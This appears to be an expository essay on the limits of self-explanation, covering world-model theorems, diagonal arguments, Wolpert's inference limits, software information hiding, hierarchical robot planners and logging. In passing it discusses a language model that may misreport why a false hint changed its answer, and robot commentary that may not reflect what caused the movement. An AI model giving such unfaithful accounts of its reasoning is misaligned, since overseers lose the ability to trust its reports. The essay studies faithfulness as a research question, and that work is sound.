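A later theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), does concern predictions. It applies to an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. The world has finitely many states, the agent can see the current one, and each action leads to a new state with some fixed probability. A goal may consist of several subgoals to be achieved in order, and the number of subgoals is its depth. The agent only has to succeed with at least $1 - \delta$ times the highest possible probability on every goal of depth up to $n$.

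Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the probabilities that govern its world. The trick is to offer it a choice between two bets. Suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it 70% of the time. We ask the agent either to press a red button and then have the door open on at most 50 of 100 pushes, or to press a blue button and have it open on more than 50. A competent agent presses blue. If we raise the number from 50, it will switch to red somewhere near 70, and so reveals roughly how often the door opens. For an action that leads to a given state with probability $P$, the error of the estimate $\hat P$ is at most

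$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an optimal agent with goals of depth 101 and $P = 0.7$, the error bound is about 0.065. The bound shrinks as the goals become longer, but it allows large relative errors for rare events. If $P = 0.01$, the bound is 0.014, so even an optimal agent might have no model of a rare failure and treat it as impossible.

In simulations with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the probabilities well even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see the whole state of their world.

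This is consistent with our feedback controller working without using $g$. The controller has only one kind of goal, to bring one output to a target and keep it there. Its rule would be the same for a gain of 1 or 6, so nobody could recover the gain by observing how it responds to errors. It could not predict what will happen in 100 attempts. Richens and colleagues prove something similar about agents that optimize only for the next step. Such an agent can be optimal even though nobody can infer the probabilities from its choices. A model becomes necessary when the agent has to do well at many goals with several steps.

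### Does the theorem apply to an agent's own subsystems?

The theorem is about an agent and its environment, and we can treat the accessible layer as the agent and the arm as its environment. The actions are then the signals the layer sends, and the states are the arm's positions. If the layer could guide the arm through any long series of positions on request, its choices would have to encode where each signal tends to move the arm from each position.

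That would be a simplified model, like the one the woman with the cup has of her arm, and need not reveal the mechanism. A petrol car and an electric car might respond to the pedal with the same probabilities. If so, we could not use the theorem to tell a driver who understood engines from one who understood batteries. The result therefore supports the view that flexible steering requires a model of a subsystem's effects, but leaves open whether steering ever requires a model of its mechanism.

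The accessible layer might need even less than this. When Minsky's walker thinks "Go that way!", other parts of her nervous system handle the sequence of steps. The conscious part then has a one-step goal, which requires no model under the theorem. It would need a model if it had to plan with several skills in a row, because it would have to predict what each would achieve.

The theorem also does not establish where in a person the model is, or whether she can describe it. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model. They do not show that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. If we treat the whole woman as the agent, an experimenter could extract a model of her arm by giving her thousands of choices, and she might still not be able to state any of it.

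An agent needs to know more to adapt to new circumstances than to pursue new goals. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier result by Richens and Everitt that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. Transition probabilities alone usually do not determine this, because when two things change together, the probabilities may not show which caused the other. By the same reasoning, someone who must keep using a damaged subsystem may need to know more about cause and effect within it than someone who uses a healthy one for a new purpose. Minsky's injured walker found this when she began to theorise about her legs.

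### Attention schema theory

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has proposed that the brain uses a crude model to control its own attention, the process that selects some information for further processing at the expense of the rest. On his attention schema theory, the model describes what attention is doing and is likely to do next, but leaves out the mechanism. In his account, people describe awareness as something without physical parts because their model of attention includes none. Such a model would be useful but wrong, like the self-models that Minsky described.

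Attention schema theory draws partly on Conant and Ashby, according to *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024), and Thobani lists Graziano among the researchers who have cited these theorems. A theorem that applies to a fixed putter gives the theory little support, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments. In people, disrupting the model of attention seems to impair voluntary control of attention.

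In 2021, Wilterson and Graziano tested the idea more directly in a simulation. An artificial agent had to follow a ball through a noisy scene and move a paddle to catch it, and they compared agents with and without an attention schema. They found that agents needed the schema to learn to control their attention. But they had built the schema in, so the experiment could not show whether an agent would develop one on its own. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* addressed this question and found that an agent with additional resources learned to use them to track its own attention better.

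Both results fit what we would expect from the mathematics. Information about the state of its attention helps the agent catch the ball, much as a note about the ship's position helps Wentworth's navigator. The agent can track where its attention is without representing how the network computes it. However, the experiments do not show that a crude model works as well as a detailed one, because they only compared agents that had a schema with agents that had none.

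A model of attention may also help an agent deal with others. Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, tested several designs in multi-agent tasks, and in their preliminary results the designs that used the schema as an internal control on attention performed best. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), agents with a schema were better at judging what other agents were attending to, and did better when two agents had to paint a scene together. Their own attention also became easier for others to read. The researchers ruled out the explanation that these networks were just more complex, and they speculate that the same may hold for people. If it does, some of our self-models may exist partly to make us predictable to other people. For that purpose, they need to be right about what we will do next, but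 not about how our brains produce it.

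## Mathematical results on how far a system can describe itself

Even if a system can steer a mechanism without a model of it, the claim that the system can't fully explain itself needs separate support. Several well-known theorems in logic seem to offer some, because they show that certain kinds of self-knowledge are impossible. Whether they apply depends on what counts as a complete self-explanation.

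A chess program that has just given up a rook could describe itself in several ways. It might hold a copy of its own source code, or a record of its present state, meaning every number in its memory. It might predict its next move, or explain to a beginner why losing the rook was worth it. A program can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, its source code is the same at every move, so a copy of it does not explain why the program gave up the rook. The mathematical results for these abilities are also very different.

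### Holding one's own description

Some systems can contain a complete description of themselves, even though a map drawn on the land it shows can't. The philosopher Josiah Royce imagined a perfect map of England drawn on the soil of England. The map is part of England, so it has to show itself, and the map on the map has to show itself too, without end. Anyone who draws it with a pen of finite width will have to leave something out.

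But a description does not have to be a picture. Consider this instruction:

> Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys it will write the same line again. The quoted half contains the words of the other half, and the other half contains instructions for making the quoted half from those words. Neither half needs to contain a smaller copy of the whole. Programmers use the same trick to write quines, programs that take no input and print their own source code. Living cells do something similar with DNA, which they read as instructions for building proteins and also copy without reading.

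Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, makes the trick general. Suppose that we number all possible programs and call the function that program $i$ computes $\varphi_i$. Let $f$ be any computable rule that turns each program's number into the number of some program. The theorem guarantees that for at least one program $n$ the rule makes no difference to what the program does:

$$\varphi_{f(n)} = \varphi_n$$

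*Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (Svozil, 2016) uses this theorem to construct a program that describes itself. For every number $y$ there is a simple program that ignores its input and prints $y$. Let $r(y)$ be the number of that program. Since $r$ is computable, the theorem gives a program $n$ that does exactly what program $r(n)$ does. Program $r(n)$ prints $n$, so program $n$ also prints $n$, its own number, from which anyone can recover its code. Another form of the theorem lets programmers write any program as if it had access to its own code. The program can then, for instance, count its own instructions or search them for a mistake.

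The theorem assumes a system that can run any program and has as much memory as it needs. It shows that some programs describe themselves, but most do not, and a system that lacks its own description may have no way to find it. Svozil points out that working out a system's rules from its behaviour is undecidable, meaning that no procedure succeeds in every case.

A system can also hold a description of itself without understanding it. A quine, a program that prints its own source code, reproduces that code perfectly but cannot answer questions about it. Similarly, a language model with access to a file of its weights could copy them out exactly, but its users would learn no more about its answers than they would from opening the file.

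### Knowing one's present state

A source description does not include the system's current state. Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not the system's changes involve chance.

In the classical case, the reason is that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system, as *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains. If a system has three switches and two of them make up the observer, the whole system has eight possible states but the observer has only four, so some different states of the whole must leave the observer in the same state. The observer could set one of its own switches to match the third, but it could not then use that switch to record anything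 else.

This result assumes that the observer is only part of the system and that whatever it knows is present in its own state. Both assumptions fit the accessible layer, so that layer cannot distinguish every state of the mind or machine it belongs to. But it may still distinguish the states that matter, just as a fuel gauge shows drivers how much petrol is left without distinguishing every arrangement of the petrol's molecules.

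In *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, Aerts proves that every observer, even one that tries to observe only itself, has some yes-or-no properties that it cannot observe perfectly in itself. Observing a property perfectly means being certain to give the right answer, "yes" or "no", whatever state the observed thing is in. The proof therefore does not rule out a self-observer that is almost always right.

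Svozil derives a limit on self-inspection from the assumption that every measurement changes what it measures. In classical physics, he notes, experimenters could in principle make this disturbance as small as they liked, for example by using a very light pendulum to measure the swing of a very heavy one. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum, because the measuring instrument and the object must exchange at least one quantum.

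That minimum hardly matters for a digital computer, which can copy numbers without altering them. In a language model, the activations at earlier tokens stay the same when later tokens draw on them. So if a model misreports why it gave an answer a sentence ago, the error didn't arise because observing those activations changed them. When a person tries to observe her own anger, however, the attempt may change the anger and make her report less accurate.

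### Predicting one's own next act

Imagine a machine with a red light and a green light, which predicts which one it will turn on and then turns on the other. Its prediction is always wrong. To turn this into a theorem, suppose that a program $P$ takes the number of any program and always correctly predicts whether that program will print 0 or 1. By Kleene's theorem, we can write a program $d$ that obtains its own number, runs $P$ on it and prints

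$$1 - P(d)$$

If $P$ predicts 0, $d$ prints 1, and if $P$ predicts 1, $d$ prints 0, so no such $P$ exists. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's proof that any list of infinite decimals leaves some out. Cantor built a missing decimal by changing the first digit of the first number, the second digit of the second, and so on down the diagonal. The argument against self-prediction depends on self-description, because $d$ can contradict the prediction only if it can obtain its own number.

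The argument assumes that $d$ receives the prediction before it acts and then does the opposite. An outsider who does not tell $d$ her prediction can run $P$ on $d$, see that it predicts 0, and correctly predict that $d$ will print 1. If $P$ runs forever without an answer, $d$ never prints anything, so no prediction is wrong.

A program also cannot always predict what it will do by running a copy of its own code. The copied code includes the step of running a copy, so each copy would start another, as in Royce's regress.

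Takács traces the argument to Karl Popper, who derived the impossibility of self-prediction from Gödel's work in two 1950 articles. Takács concludes from the paradox that scientific determinism contradicts itself. This may be true of determinism in Popper's sense, which holds that a predictor inside the world could calculate every event in advance. But the paradox does not refute the weaker claim that each state of the world fixes the next, since the machine with the two lights can be deterministic.

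Unlike that machine, most systems also don't simply do the opposite of what they are told they will do. Suppose a man eats two biscuits plus half the number that a forecaster tells him he will eat. If the forecaster says ten, he eats seven. If the forecaster says four, he eats four. A forecaster can allow for the effect of announcing a forecast as long as at least one forecast would still be correct once announced. The machine with two lights has no such forecast, because it always shows the colour that was not predicted.

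In 1960, Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, argued that a choice can be "logically indeterminate" for the person making it even if a scientist could predict it. Suppose a scientist works out from the state of a woman's brain that she will order tea. If she came to believe this, her brain would no longer be in the state the scientist examined, so the prediction might fail. She is therefore not bound to believe it until she has made up her mind.

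In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) objects that engineers already know how to make predictions that allow for the effect of learning them, as in adaptive control. The forecast that the man will eat four biscuits is one such prediction. MacKay could reply that the forecast comes true only if the man goes along with it, and that if he ignores it and eats two, he was right not to believe it. The dispute is about what a person must believe before deciding, so its outcome doesn't affect ordinary self-prediction. For example, a woman who orders tea every morning can predict tomorrow's order very well.

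Rice's theorem states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "sorry". The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, some of which are easy to check, such as whether it is longer than a thousand lines. The theorem also assumes that programs have unlimited memory and time, and that a single procedure must give the right answer for every program.

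It may be easy to find out what a particular program will do. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so we can run it to see which token it will rate most likely. In principle, we could even find out what a real computer will do in the long run by waiting until its memory returns to an earlier state and it starts repeating itself. But a memory of only 300 bits has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible states, so this could take far too long to be useful.

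### Questions that no device can answer about itself

Wolpert's own results do not depend on what a computer can compute. He considers every history of the universe that the laws of physics allow, and defines an inference device by its setup and its conclusion. The setup is how someone has configured the device, including the question it has to answer, and the conclusion is yes or no. A device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value. A person with a thermometer infers the temperature in this sense if she can always say correctly whether it is 17 degrees, whether it is 18, and so on.

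No device can infer its own conclusion, because it cannot correctly answer the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" Both yes and no would be wrong. If $Y = 1$ means yes and $Y = -1$ means no, a correct answer would require $Y = -Y$. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) describes such proofs as extensions of the paradox of Epimenides, the Cretan who said that all Cretans are liars.

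Two devices cannot get around this by inferring each other if neither device's setup restricts the other's. If the first is asked whether the second will answer no, and the second is asked whether the first will answer yes, the first is right only if their answers differ and the second only if they agree, so they cannot both be right. Wolpert also derives a limit on how accurately two devices can infer each other when their answers are only probably right. But one device may still infer the other correctly, so an outside observer can sometimes know what a system cannot know about itself.

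These results require few assumptions and hold even without chaos or quantum uncertainty, and for machines more powerful than any computer we could build. Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong, in a limited sense, to think that enough knowledge of the present would allow unerring prediction of the future. *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* applies the same kind of result to human beings, alone or in groups, and even to a computer whose input already contains the right answer. The question about answering no shows why such a computer can still fail. Whatever its input contains, it has to give some answer, and giving that answer makes it false.

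The results apply only when correctness must be guaranteed, and each device fails only on some questions. Wolpert says the limits are often irrelevant in practice, because we usually care about particular questions rather than all of them. He proves that for any quantity with at least two possible values, some device can infer it.

Wolpert's theorems cover memory as well as prediction, so they also rule out an infallible record of the past. They don't undermine explanations of past acts, because the question that defeats a device is one whose right answer is tied to the opposite of whatever the device concludes. When the woman with the cup says why she reached for it, the truth isn't tied to her answer in this way, though she may still be wrong for other reasons.

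### How much of a state fits into words

An account that someone can understand also has to be short. Take a language model with 80 layers, each of which produces 8,192 numbers per token, at 16 bits per number. At each token position it computes

$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 16 = 10{,}485{,}760$$

bits of activations. It then outputs one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, which can convey at most $\log_2 128{,}000$, or about 17 bits. To write out its activations at a single position, the model would need roughly 617,000 tokens. Each of those tokens would come with another 10.5 million bits of activations, so the transcript would fall further behind the longer it went on.

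This comparison overstates the problem because many of the bits are redundant. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so neighbouring layers have much in common. The model's weights and the text so far also determine all the activations. A 1,000-token prompt contains at most 17,000 bits, and anyone who has the model and the prompt can recompute the 10.5 million bits.

Many of the activations are also irrelevant to any one question. In the earlier triangle example, a model changes its answer from 30 cm to 32 cm because of a false hint. To explain the change, the model has to mention the hint, but it doesn't have to mention the activations that kept its grammar correct.

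Finally, an explanation can use many tokens, and 500 tokens could carry up to 8,500 bits. Ordinary English carries less, because readers can predict much of each sentence, but 100 bits can distinguish one explanation from more than $10^{30}$ possibilities.

Still, if a system has more possible states than possible reports, some different states must lead to the same report, just as the observer made of two switches had to treat some states alike. Every report of manageable length is therefore a simplification. For the report to be good, something in the system has to select the causes that mattered. Having room to mention the hint does not help if no information about the hint's influence reaches the process that produces the report.

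A system's computation may also have no short description. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Counting the possible programs shows that most objects have no description much shorter than themselves. Of all bit strings of a given length, fewer than one in 500 can be described in at least ten fewer bits. Trained networks are far from random strings, so many of their computations probably have short descriptions. But the steps behind a particular answer may not, and no general procedure can find the shortest description of every object. If those steps have no short description, a complete account of them might be as unintelligible as Minsky expected a full view of our own wiring to be.

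These limits apply equally to an outsider's explanations. A researcher writing a paper about the model also has to fit her account into words, and may not find a short description. Limited bandwidth is therefore no reason to think that a system must explain itself worse than an outsider could.

### Do the theorems apply to any intelligent system?

Breuer's limit applies even to a set of three switches, and Wolpert's applies to any device that answers yes or no. Neither limit depends on intelligence, so we can't use these results to show that intelligence keeps a system from fully explaining itself, or to learn what is special about minds.

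Some simple systems also explain themselves fairly well. For example, a program might turn on the heating whenever the temperature falls below 18 degrees, and record the reading and the rule each time. Its entry "17 degrees, below 18, heating on" gives the causally important steps of that action. The entry is true even though the program cannot distinguish every state of the computer it runs on, and even though we could change the program slightly so that it acts contrary to its own predictions.

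A full self-explanation only has to be faithful about the steps that mattered causally. The theorems exclude a much stronger kind of self-knowledge, in which a system infallibly predicts everything it will do or one part of it can distinguish every state of the whole. They do not prevent a model from truthfully reporting that it answered 32 because of the hint. That report is true if the hint caused the answer, even if the model can report nothing else about its own workings. Only measurements of faithfulness can settle whether language models make such reports reliably.

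## Engineered systems whose upper layers use lower ones blindly

Minsky had to infer that parts of the mind use one another without access to each other's workings. We know this happens in software because programmers build it that way on purpose and have written down their reasons. Their systems show how far one part can control another without knowing how it works, and what has to be added before such a system can explain itself.

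### Hiding decisions

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two designs for a program that indexes titles. The program lists every version of a title you can get by moving words from the front to the back, so *The Pickwick Papers* also appears as "Pickwick Papers The" and "Papers The Pickwick". It then sorts the whole list alphabetically.

In one design, each module (a separately written piece of the program) carries out one step of the work. The modules share tables in memory, so they all depend on how those tables store letters. If someone stops packing four characters into each unit of memory, every module has to change. In the other design, a single module stores the lines, and the others call it to get, for instance, the third letter of the second word of line 7. Only the storage module depends on the storage format, so only it has to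 change.

Parnas called this information hiding. He advised designers to list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to make each module hide one of them from the rest. Separate groups could then work with little communication, and a reader could study the program one module at a time. Parnas admitted, however, that he was judging subjectively when he called his second design more readable.

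Parnas also found a mistake in the better of his two designs. It required the module that rotates the words to deliver the rotated titles in a particular order, which ruled out a version that produced them in alphabetical order from the start and left the sorting module with nothing to do. Once other modules can rely on a detail, nobody can change it without checking all of them. Minsky explained opacity mostly by how hard it would be for one part of a mind to understand another. Parnas adds that a system can be better off if its parts don't use information about how the others work.

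### Parts that settle before they matter

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) argued that systems made of fairly independent parts are also easier to produce, with or without a designer. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, Tempus has to put down his unfinished watch, and it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, then joins ten groups into a larger one, so he loses only a little work when he is interrupted.

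Simon estimated that if there is a 1% chance of an interruption as each part goes in, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. His figure is rough because it counts only five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although most of them succeed and take ten. An exact calculation gives about 2,000, which is still too slow for Tempus to stay in business. Simon thought evolution works under similar conditions, so that complex organisms arise much faster if the intermediate forms are stable.

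He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak, but not negligible, compared with those inside each part. His example is a well-insulated building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Suppose a temperature difference between neighbouring cubicles halves every 10 minutes, and one between rooms halves every 10 hours. After two hours, a 10-degree difference between cubicles has shrunk to about 0.002 degrees, while one between rooms is still 8.7 degrees. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the building's temperature changes.

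Simon's general result is that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run, as one room depends on the average temperature next door. No part of the system, and nobody studying it, then needs to keep track of everything at once. For a simplified model to be good enough, the details inside a subsystem must settle or average out before they affect other subsystems.

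### Saving a file

A text editor saves a letter through a very narrow interface. On a Unix-like system, the editor first opens the file by name and receives a small number that stands for the file. It then makes a call that passes that number, the memory address where the text begins, and the text's length, say 5,000 bytes.

The file system finds free space on the disk. If it divides the disk into blocks of 4,096 bytes, the letter needs two, which don't have to be next to each other. The operating system usually keeps the text in memory for a while and sends it to the disk later, along with other data. A solid-state drive then picks the physical cells. It may move the text months later to spread the wear, and the file system has no record of the move. The editor's programmer can ignore all of this, and the same call works for a memory stick or a server in another country.

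The call returns 5,000 if the system accepted the whole text, a smaller number if it accepted only part, and −1 if the call failed. After a failure, the editor can also look up an error code, such as the one for a full disk. That code does not identify any disk block, but it is enough for the editor to ask the user to delete something. The interface therefore covers what the subsystem does and some of the ways it fails, much like the woman's knowledge of her arm.

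Even the answer 5,000 means only that the operating system has taken the text, which may still be only in memory, where a power cut would erase it. An editor that needs to be sure must also call fsync, which waits until the device reports that it has stored the data.

### Planning with skills as closed boxes

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, has a mathematical version of this arrangement. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option as a course of action with three parts: a set of states in which it can start, a policy that chooses the actions while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping when it reaches each state. An option for opening a door can start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops when the door is open.

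To plan with an option $o$ from a state $s$, a program needs two things. One is the total reward it can expect along the way,

$$r_s^o = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k}\right]$$

where $k$ is the number of steps the option takes and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The other is where the option is likely to end,

$$p_{ss'}^o = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, p(s',k)$$

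where $p(s',k)$ is the probability that it ends in state $s'$ after $k$ steps. The policy appears in neither result.

Suppose that each step costs 1 point and that $\gamma$ is 0.9. The robot opens the door in two steps 80% of the time, and otherwise gives up after four. The expected reward is then $0.8 \times (-1.9) + 0.2 \times (-3.439)$, or about −2.21, and the discounted weight on an open door is $0.8 \times 0.9^2$, or 0.648. If an open door is worth 10 points and a shut one is worth 0, the option is worth $-2.21 + 6.48$, or 4.27. The planner can compare this with the value of climbing through the window. It would get the same value for the option if the robot used its other hand or a different mechanism, as long as the times and results stayed the same.

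In one example, Sutton and colleagues gave a program a map of four rooms joined by hallways. The program calculated each square's value by working backwards from a goal. When it planned using only single steps, each round of calculation extended the correct values by one square. When it used ready-made options for walking to a hallway, the correct values spread a room at a time, and if the goal was a hallway, every square had an accurate value after two rounds. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could never reach it, so the program needed single steps as well.

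The researchers supplied accurate models of these options in advance. In another experiment, the program had no such models and learned the value of each option by trial and error. It recorded where each option started and ended, how long it took and what reward it brought, and treated the option as an "indivisible, opaque unit", as Sutton and colleagues put it. With the hallway options available, the program reached the goal much sooner, even on its first attempt.

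Sutton and colleagues then improved on this by letting the planner interrupt an option. At each step, the planner compares the value of continuing the option with the value of switching, and they prove that switching whenever it looks better does not make the overall result worse. The comparison uses only the current state and the results the planner expects from there, so the planner doesn't have to read the option's policy, even though they describe this as looking inside options. Similarly, the woman who stops halfway because the cup is her friend's doesn't need to know how her arm was getting there.

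### Robots that take instructions from a language model

Robot builders now use this arrangement with learned parts at both levels. In Google's SayCan (2022), a language model rated how useful each skill on a fixed list would be as the next step. A separate learned score estimated how likely each skill was to succeed in the robot's current situation, and the robot carried out the skill with the best combined rating. In more recent systems, the upper level writes its own instructions for the lower one. The upper level is usually a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. The lower level is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and an instruction and produces movements. In *τ0-VLA* (2026), for example, the upper level chooses the subtask and the lower level works out how to carry it out.

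Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, treat such robots as a case of the options framework, in which the sentence selects the option. They compared three ways of controlling a two-armed robot. The "flat" version sent the whole task straight to the motor model. The simple hierarchy added a planner that looked at the raw image and issued a new instruction at fixed intervals. In the best hierarchy, the planner also reasoned before answering, received a text description of the scene and notes from earlier attempts, and moved on only when a separate check found that the last instruction had succeeded.

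| | Short tasks | Long tasks | Tasks needing reasoning | Fruits placed correctly by a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 |
| Simple hierarchy | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
| Best hierarchy | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |

The simple planner made no difference on short tasks, where there is little to plan, but the best hierarchy more than doubled success on long ones. In simulation, the best version also had an unfair advantage because it received data from the simulator about which objects were touching. The real robot had only its cameras and still did well, but the test was small, with only 15 fruits.

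*HiVLA* (2026) reports a similar gain on a real robot. With one cup on the table, a two-level system picked it up and placed it correctly in 21 of 30 attempts, compared with 4 for a single-level system. With three cups, the results were 6 and 0. So a planner helps, but it can't make up for everything the lower level does badly.

An upper layer can send instructions to a lower one as sentences, code, images or learned vectors. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, says that sentences are flexible but can be ambiguous, code is precise but brittle, and images of the goal are detailed but take a lot of computation to generate. Helix, a system that the robotics company Figure announced in 2025, passes a learned vector from its upper level to its lower one. A vector can carry distinctions that nobody has a word for, but an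 engineer can't read it as she would a sentence. She would first have to find out what the numbers mean to know what instruction the planner sent.

### How the upper level finds out about failures

A planner without access to the motor model's workings still needs a way to detect its failures. Hu and colleagues tried three ways of deciding when to issue the next instruction. A success detector, which checks from the scene whether the robot has carried out the last instruction, worked consistently well and still worked when it made a moderate number of mistakes. A fixed timer of four to eight seconds was a reasonable substitute. Having the planner predict how long each movement would take worked worst, probably because the motor model's behaviour varies too much between attempts.

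The detector therefore judges the movement from outside. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes the same task for Google DeepMind's robots, in which a model receives images and the instruction and has to classify the attempt as a success or a failure. In one example, the robot has to move a packet of biscuits to a shelf, and no single camera shows enough to tell whether it succeeded.

Recognizing when to end an action seems easier for a robot planner than tracking progress through a task. According to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, the planner that Google DeepMind released in July 2026 identified the moment to end an action with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of about a second, but it correctly identified which fifth of a task the robot had reached only 57.4% of the time. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) warns that developers mostly test such planners offline, on answering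 questions, pointing and spatial skills, so their value to a working robot has yet to be shown.

The planner also needs information about what its motor model can do, and the wording of a task is a poor guide to this. Innovation Post reports tests in which one humanoid robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. By November, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, robots with the next version were assembling car parts at several Mercedes-Benz factories with a 96% success rate. The factory result is hard to compare with the light bulb tests because developers can make a robot much more reliable by narrowing its task.

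Hu and colleagues ran the robot ten times on the same task and had a model summarise what worked. These notes improved the planner's later performance, but summaries of the current attempt did not help. The planner seems to have gained a simplified model of the robot's abilities by watching it, which is how Minsky thought the agencies of a mind learn about one another.

### Logs, traces and other added instruments

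Suppose one of these robots drops a cup and somebody asks why. The planner can repeat the instruction it sent and describe what the camera showed. But the interface returned no information about the grip, so an answer such as "the cup was slippery" would be a guess.

Ordinary software has the same problem, and programmers solve it by adding error codes, logs and traces. An error code is a number from a fixed list of known failures. A log is a running record of events that a programmer chose to record. In a trace, each request carries an identifying number that every component handling it records, so an engineer can later reconstruct the request's path. Someone has to write the code for all of these. In the design that Parnas preferred, the storage module jumps to an error-handling routine if another module calls it wrongly, but the programmers of those other modules have to write the routine.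 His sorting module does not indicate when it sorts, so a programmer who wanted to know would need a line added inside it to record the time.

Such a record has an advantage over a guess because it comes from the code that did the work, but it can still mislead. If an editor logs "letter saved" as soon as the operating system accepts the text, and the power fails before the text reaches the disk, the entry is false. The programmer has to know how saving works to put the log line in the right place. Explaining too much also causes a problem, because once other programs read a log, nobody can freely change its format, and the module no longer hides what Parnas wanted it to hide.

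Some robots write out reasons as they move, but this commentary is not a log of what caused the movement. *DualVLA* (2025) gives an outside judge the task, pictures of the movement and the commentary, and the judge scores from 0 to 10 how well the commentary matches what the robot did. This would catch a robot that says it is reaching for the plate and then picks up the cup. But commentary could match the movement without having caused it, so a high score is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness.

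Most software, then, can be fully explained without being able to explain itself, because the full explanation is outside the running system, in the source code and its developers' knowledge. A file system's developers can explain where the letter went, even though the editor can't.

### When hidden details come through

Interfaces never completely hide the layers below them. The programmer Joel Spolsky gave this problem its usual name in 2002, when he wrote that all non-trivial abstractions are leaky to some degree. An abstraction leaks when its user has to deal with something it was meant to hide. Leaks often involve speed. For example, saving a million tiny files takes far longer than saving one file of the same total size, though the calls look alike, because the file system must create a separate entry for each file.

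A more serious leak came to light in 2018. Developers of the database PostgreSQL had assumed that if fsync reported a failure, their program could call it again. But after a failed attempt, Linux could mark the data in memory as safely stored. The second call then reported success, although the data had never reached the disk. The developers changed the database to stop after a failed fsync and recover from its own record of recent changes. They had to learn one fact about how Linux treats data after a failed write, but they didn't need to learn how the disk works.

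Skills are leaky abstractions too. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, says that a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors can skip learning the motor control involved. But if a door is stuck and needs an unusual push and jiggle, the skill may fail, and a planner that can only call the skill cannot make those movements itself. A robot that controlled each movement separately might manage it. Minsky's walker with the injured leg has a similar problem when "Go that way!" stops working.

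When an interface is used outside the conditions it was made for, someone has to know something about the mechanism. Usually a small part of it is enough, and that knowledge need not be in the upper layer. The database still has no model of Linux, but its developers learned the fact and changed the rule it follows.

### Interfaces that nobody designed

Software is a good example of controlling something without knowing how it works, but it differs from minds and trained networks in ways that matter for self-explanation. Programmers decide what each call does and document it, whereas a brain or a trained network has to learn most of its internal signals, and nobody documents them.

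A learned interface can also change when the layer beneath it is retrained, whereas a programmer can rewrite the inside of a file system without changing any of its calls. When Hu and colleagues gave a motor model further training on a single instruction, it became less responsive to other instructions, and the robot's overall success rate fell from 73% to 32%. The planner still sent sensible instructions, but they no longer had the same effects.

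The parts are also not always separate. In *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025), the planner scores possible subgoals by how likely they are to succeed, much as an option's model would, but the same network also produces the movements. Its designers trained both levels together, so we can't assume that the planner has no information about how the robot moves. The same is true of a language model, because a transformer, the kind of network behind it, has no separate processors for talking and for adding numbers.

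Even in software, the boundaries between modules may be absent from the running program. Parnas pointed out that his two designs could become the same running program, because the modules are ways of dividing the work among people. To make the better design efficient, a tool might have to merge the modules until their separation was no longer clear in the final code. We can still go back to the version of a program that people wrote, but for a brain or a trained network we have only the running version.

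Simon's watchmaker parable gives some reason to expect separate parts in a brain, which evolved through many stable intermediate forms, but less reason to expect them in a trained network. Training adjusts all the network's weights together, and an interruption loses almost no progress because engineers can save the weights. If a network does have nearly independent parts, that must be for some other reason, such as the structure of the tasks it learned.

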